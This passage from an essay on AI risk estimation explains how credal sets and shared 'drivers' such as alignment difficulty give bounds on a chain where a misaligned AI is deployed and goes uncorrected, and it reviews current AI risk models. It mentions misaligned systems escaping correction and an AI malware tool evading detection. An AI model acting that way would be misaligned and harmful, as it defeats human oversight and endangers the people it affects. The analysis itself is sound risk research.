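| Product of conditional ranges | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.61 | 0.059 to 0.245 |
| Product of marginal ranges | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.58 | 0.062 to 0.278 |

The conditional ranges are correct, so multiplying them gives valid bounds, but neither bound can be reached. The upper bound combines a 0.80 probability of deployment, which requires q = 0.2, with a 0.61 probability that nobody corrects the system, which requires q = 0.6.

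The marginal product also contains the right range, but only because two errors happen to roughly cancel in this chain. Multiplying marginals understates the link between "misaligned" and "not corrected" and ignores the opposite link between each of them and "deployed". For "misaligned and not corrected" alone, the same method gave an upper end of 0.35, but the correct value was 0.44.

So far, the probabilities within each state have been exact. If the estimator allows each of the six to vary by 0.05 in either direction, the products range from 0.223 to 0.363 for the hard state and from 0.011 to 0.050 for the easy state. The chain's probability then ranges from 0.053 to 0.238.

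### Why the extreme points are enough

Q usually contains infinitely many distributions, but the estimator only has to check its extreme points. The total in step 5 is linear in the state probabilities, so an average of two distributions gives a total between their totals. With two states, the extreme points are the two ends of the range for q.

More states need more care, as the next example shows. Suppose alignment can also be of medium difficulty, in which case the steps have probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, with a product of 0.336. The estimator gives "easy" and "medium" at least 0.2 each and "hard" at least 0.1. That leaves 0.5 to distribute, and each extreme point gives all of it to one state:

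| Probabilities of easy, medium, hard | Probability of the chain |
|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.115 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.269 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.245 |

The range is 0.115 to 0.269. With these invented numbers, the risk reaches the upper end when the problem is moderately hard, because such a problem causes too few visible failures to deter developers. An estimate with only two states would not have shown this.

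An estimator who has a best guess can also build Q around it. *Computing with Sets of Probability Measures*, by Cozman, da Rocha and de Campos, describes a set from robust statistics that contains every distribution whose probability for every event differs from the best guess by less than a fixed amount. If the best guess is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for the three states and the limit is 0.1, the extreme cases move 0.1 of probability from one state to another. The chain's probability is 0.229 under the best guess and ranges from 0.198 to 0.260 over the set.

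If the estimator states Q through linear constraints like these, linear programming can find the smallest and largest totals. It can also find bounds on probabilities updated on evidence, because a standard transformation turns optimizing the ratio in Bayes' rule into a linear program.

*Credal Networks* (Cozman and Mauá, 2020) gives the general theorem. If every local credal set is closed and convex, and the estimator can choose from each one separately, then the lower and upper probabilities of any event each occur at some combination of the sets' extreme points. With a range in each of the six cells and a range for q, there are at most 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The procedure above needs only four products because the catastrophe never becomes less likely when a step's probability rises. For other events, such as "exactly one of the steps occurs", the estimator should check all the combinations.

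### Sets built from experts' whole answers

Estimators who cannot identify a driver can instead build a joint credal set from experts' answers. Each expert answers every question, and the estimator combines that expert's answers into one joint distribution. The joint credal set is the convex hull of these distributions.

Suppose one expert gives the first step a probability of 0.9 and the second, given the first, 0.1. Another expert gives 0.1 and then 0.9. Both conclude that the catastrophe has a probability of 0.09, so the joint set gives exactly 0.09. The envelope of each step, meaning the range from the lowest answer to the highest, is 0.1 to 0.9, so the product interval is 0.01 to 0.81. Averaging the answers step by step gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is also wrong according to both experts.

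The experts agree that the catastrophe has probability 0.09, but not on what prevents it. The first expert thinks the chain breaks at the first step with probability 0.1 and at the second with probability 0.81. The second expert's figures are 0.9 and 0.01. The difference matters if someone can reduce the probability of one step by 0.05. Reducing the second step's probability lowers the first expert's total to 0.045, but the second expert's only to 0.085. Reducing the first step's probability lowers the first expert's total to 0.085 and the second expert's to 0.045. A report that gave only the agreed 0.09 would leave out this disagreement.

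The procedure above also covers this case, with "which expert is right" as the driver and one state for each expert. If the estimator has no view about who is right, Q contains every distribution over the experts, and the range runs from the lowest expert's total to the highest. A view about who is right narrows the range. For example, Carlsmith's total is 5% and Soares's is 69%, so an observer who gives each at least a 30% chance of being right gets a range of 24% to 50%.

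This method requires collecting estimates for whole chains of events. *30 Years of Credal Networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2021) uses the example of a 1951 US intelligence estimate that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When asked what they had meant, the analysts gave probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. Because that range covers only one event, it doesn't show whether the analysts who said 0.8 also thought an attack was more likely to end in invasion, so it can't be used to build a joint set.

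The set can also be too narrow because it contains only complete views that somebody holds. If all the experts make the same mistake, the range will not show it. Two experts who both say 0.09 are weak evidence that the probability is exactly 0.09. The estimator can reduce the narrowness by asking each expert for a range at each step, calculating each expert's interval, and reporting the span from the lowest endpoint to the highest.

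### A choice between two policies

Using a joint set instead of separate ranges can change which policy looks best. Suppose the chain has only the steps "deployed" and "misaligned", and a government can afford only one of two policies. One lowers the probability of deployment by 0.25, whether alignment is hard or easy. The other lowers the probability of misalignment by 0.25. The government wants the policy with the lower worst-case risk.

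| Probability of "deployed and misaligned" | Cut deployment | Cut misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| If alignment is hard | 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 |
| If alignment is easy | 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Worst case, q anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.195 | 0.22 |
| Worst case, q from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Worst case from separate ranges, q from 0 to 1 | 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 | 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495 |

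If the government knows nothing about how hard alignment is, the joint set favours cutting deployment. Separate ranges favour cutting misalignment, because their worst case combines a deployment estimate that assumes alignment is easy with a misalignment estimate that assumes it is hard.

The reversal depends on Q. With q between 0.2 and 0.6, the joint set also favours cutting misalignment. Cutting deployment lowers the risk by 0.25 times the probability of misalignment, and cutting misalignment lowers it by 0.25 times the probability of deployment, so the better policy targets the less likely step. Deployment is at least as likely as misalignment whenever q is 0.6 or less, so cutting misalignment is never worse in that range, and the government doesn't need a worst-case rule to choose it.

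The reversal also depends on the decision rule. Suppose that q can be anything from 0 to 1, and the government wants to minimise its largest regret, meaning how much higher the risk is than it would have been under the other policy. The largest regret is 0.15 for cutting deployment, which occurs if alignment is easy, and 0.10 for cutting misalignment, which occurs if alignment is hard, so this rule favours cutting misalignment.

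### What current AI risk models do

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI risk models and reports on a workshop with 22 experts. It mainly covers misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, along with some loss-of-control risks. It compares two proposals. One splits an attack into steps, fits a probability distribution to expert estimates for each step, and samples from the distributions. The other judges whether a cyber threat crosses a risk threshold, using a Bayesian network that includes defensive measures.

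Neither proposal uses credal sets. Most current models treat uncertain parameters as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". In their example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the AI succeeds at each with probability 0.2 if it is weak at such work and 0.8 if it is strong, with equal chances of either. Sampling the five success rates separately gives the whole attack an average success probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, while using the same skill level for all five steps gives about 16%.

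The arrows in a Bayesian network represent dependence between events, so modellers must decide separately whether the uncertain numbers in its tables vary together. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) represents attack scenarios as a Bayesian network and samples from it. Modellers could link the success rates in such a network by adding the AI's general skill as a variable with an arrow to every step.

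Copulas, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists alongside Bayesian networks, are another option. A copula is a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. It requires a figure for the strength of the dependence, which is hard to estimate for unprecedented events. A named driver is easier to argue about because people can discuss what would happen in each of its states.

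*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) relates AI regulation to checking whether a bet is acceptable under every distribution in a credal set. This concerns how to write rules, not how to combine the steps of a risk estimate.

### When the driver is wrong or incomplete

If an estimator picks a poor driver, the result is still correct as long as the ranges within each state really are conditional on the earlier steps, because the law of total probability holds for any set of states. But the range will be wider than it could be.

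Assuming that the steps are independent within each state can make the risk estimate too low. Suppose that when alignment is easy, developers are equally likely to be racing each other or not. A system is misaligned with probability 0.5 if they are racing and 0.1 if not, and it goes uncorrected with probability 0.2 if they are racing and 0 if not. The averages are 0.3 and 0.1, as in the original table, but the probability that both steps occur is 0.05, not the 0.03 that independence would give. If racing doesn't affect deployment, the chain's range becomes 0.094 to 0.191 instead of 0.079 to 0.184.

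To look for a missing driver, the estimator can suppose that alignment is easy and ask whether learning that a system is misaligned would change their range for "not corrected". If it would, something besides the difficulty of alignment links the steps. The estimator can then add a second driver or enter the conditional probability, which here is 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17.

Two drivers with two states each have four combinations, and Q has to cover all four. Suppose the chain's probability is 0.40 if alignment is hard and timelines are short, 0.20 if alignment is hard and timelines are long, 0.05 if alignment is easy and timelines are short, and 0.01 if alignment is easy and timelines are long. The probability of "hard" is between 0.2 and 0.6, and the probability of "short" is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the drivers are independent, the chain's probability ranges from 0.070 to 0.219. If nothing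 is known about how they relate, the bounds for unknown interaction give a range of 0.060 to 0.248. This range is only slightly wider, so an estimator who doubts the independence assumption loses little precision by dropping it here.

Feedback is harder to represent. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent failures reducing deployment, which then reduces failures. The hard/easy table avoids the loop by giving deployment a lower probability when alignment is hard. A modeller who needs the details can give each variable a separate version for each period, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this adds parameters and uncertainty.

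### More numbers, and false precision

Adding a driver with two states to a three-step chain raises the number of ranges needed from three to six, plus a range for q. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) concludes that early AI risk models must rely heavily on expert judgement, because many of the risks have no precedent. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop said that few people know both the relevant field and AI development well.

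Still, a driver can describe dependence with few inputs. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. A two-state driver can describe links among ten steps with 21 ranges, 20 for the steps and one for q, while the simple chain needs 10. This advantage disappears as drivers are added, because each new two-state driver doubles the number of combinations of driver states.

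Experts also don't have to give exact numbers. Cozman and Mauá describe a credal network about where cancer patients die, built from the records of 116 patients. Its inputs included ranges (for example, 60% to 80% of patients were only partly informed about how close death was) and comparisons (for example, one state of awareness was more likely than another). The results were ranges too. Even with full access to home care, the probability of dying at home fell from 76–83% to 19–40% if the family preferred a hospital.

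Some modellers use language models to simulate experts, which would make a large table of estimates easier to fill in. But estimates from one language model all depend on the same training data, so an error in that data could affect every cell and act as a shared driver of the estimates.

A detailed model can also give a narrower range than the evidence justifies. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted whether complex models were worth building when the data are so poor. They also warn that modelling dependence can introduce new parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. The range of 0.079 to 0.184 is narrow partly because the six probabilities in the table are exact. Allowing each to vary by 0.1 in either direction widens the range to 0.034 to 0.302. An estimator should widen the inputs until they believe them and report whatever range results.

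Some inputs matter much less than others. In the example, easy alignment contributes only 0.011 of the upper end of 0.184, and doubling the easy product raises the upper end to 0.194. An estimator worried about the upper end should therefore focus on the hard column and the highest believable value of q.

### Fallbacks

If the estimator can't justify a driver but can give conditional ranges, multiplying those ranges still gives a safe interval, though usually a wider one. If experts have already given conditional answers, the estimator can keep each expert's chain of answers together without asking new questions.

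Sometimes the estimator has several plausible models, each with a different driver and its own range, and can't choose between them. If they trust all the models, the answer must lie where the ranges overlap. If they trust only that at least one model is right, they need the whole span of the ranges. If the ranges have no value in common, at least one model is wrong.

Jackson and colleagues prefer to average the models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can check their models every day, but we have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set the weights. Until someone finds another basis for them, I think it is more honest to report the span.

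Jackson and colleagues also suggest that agreement between models about which policies work best may matter more than agreement about the size of the risk. Agreement about policies is useful only if the models differ in how they treat dependence. In the policy example, models that multiplied separate ranges, with q unknown, would all support cutting misalignment, even though the joint set supports cutting deployment under the same worst-case rule.

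Which end of the range to use depends on the decision. A regulator checking a safety limit should compare it with the upper probability, since the lower one could be far below the true risk. But even the upper probability covers only the chain in the model. Many current models include only some of the ways a catastrophe could happen, so Jackson and colleagues regard these models' results as closer to lower bounds on total risk.
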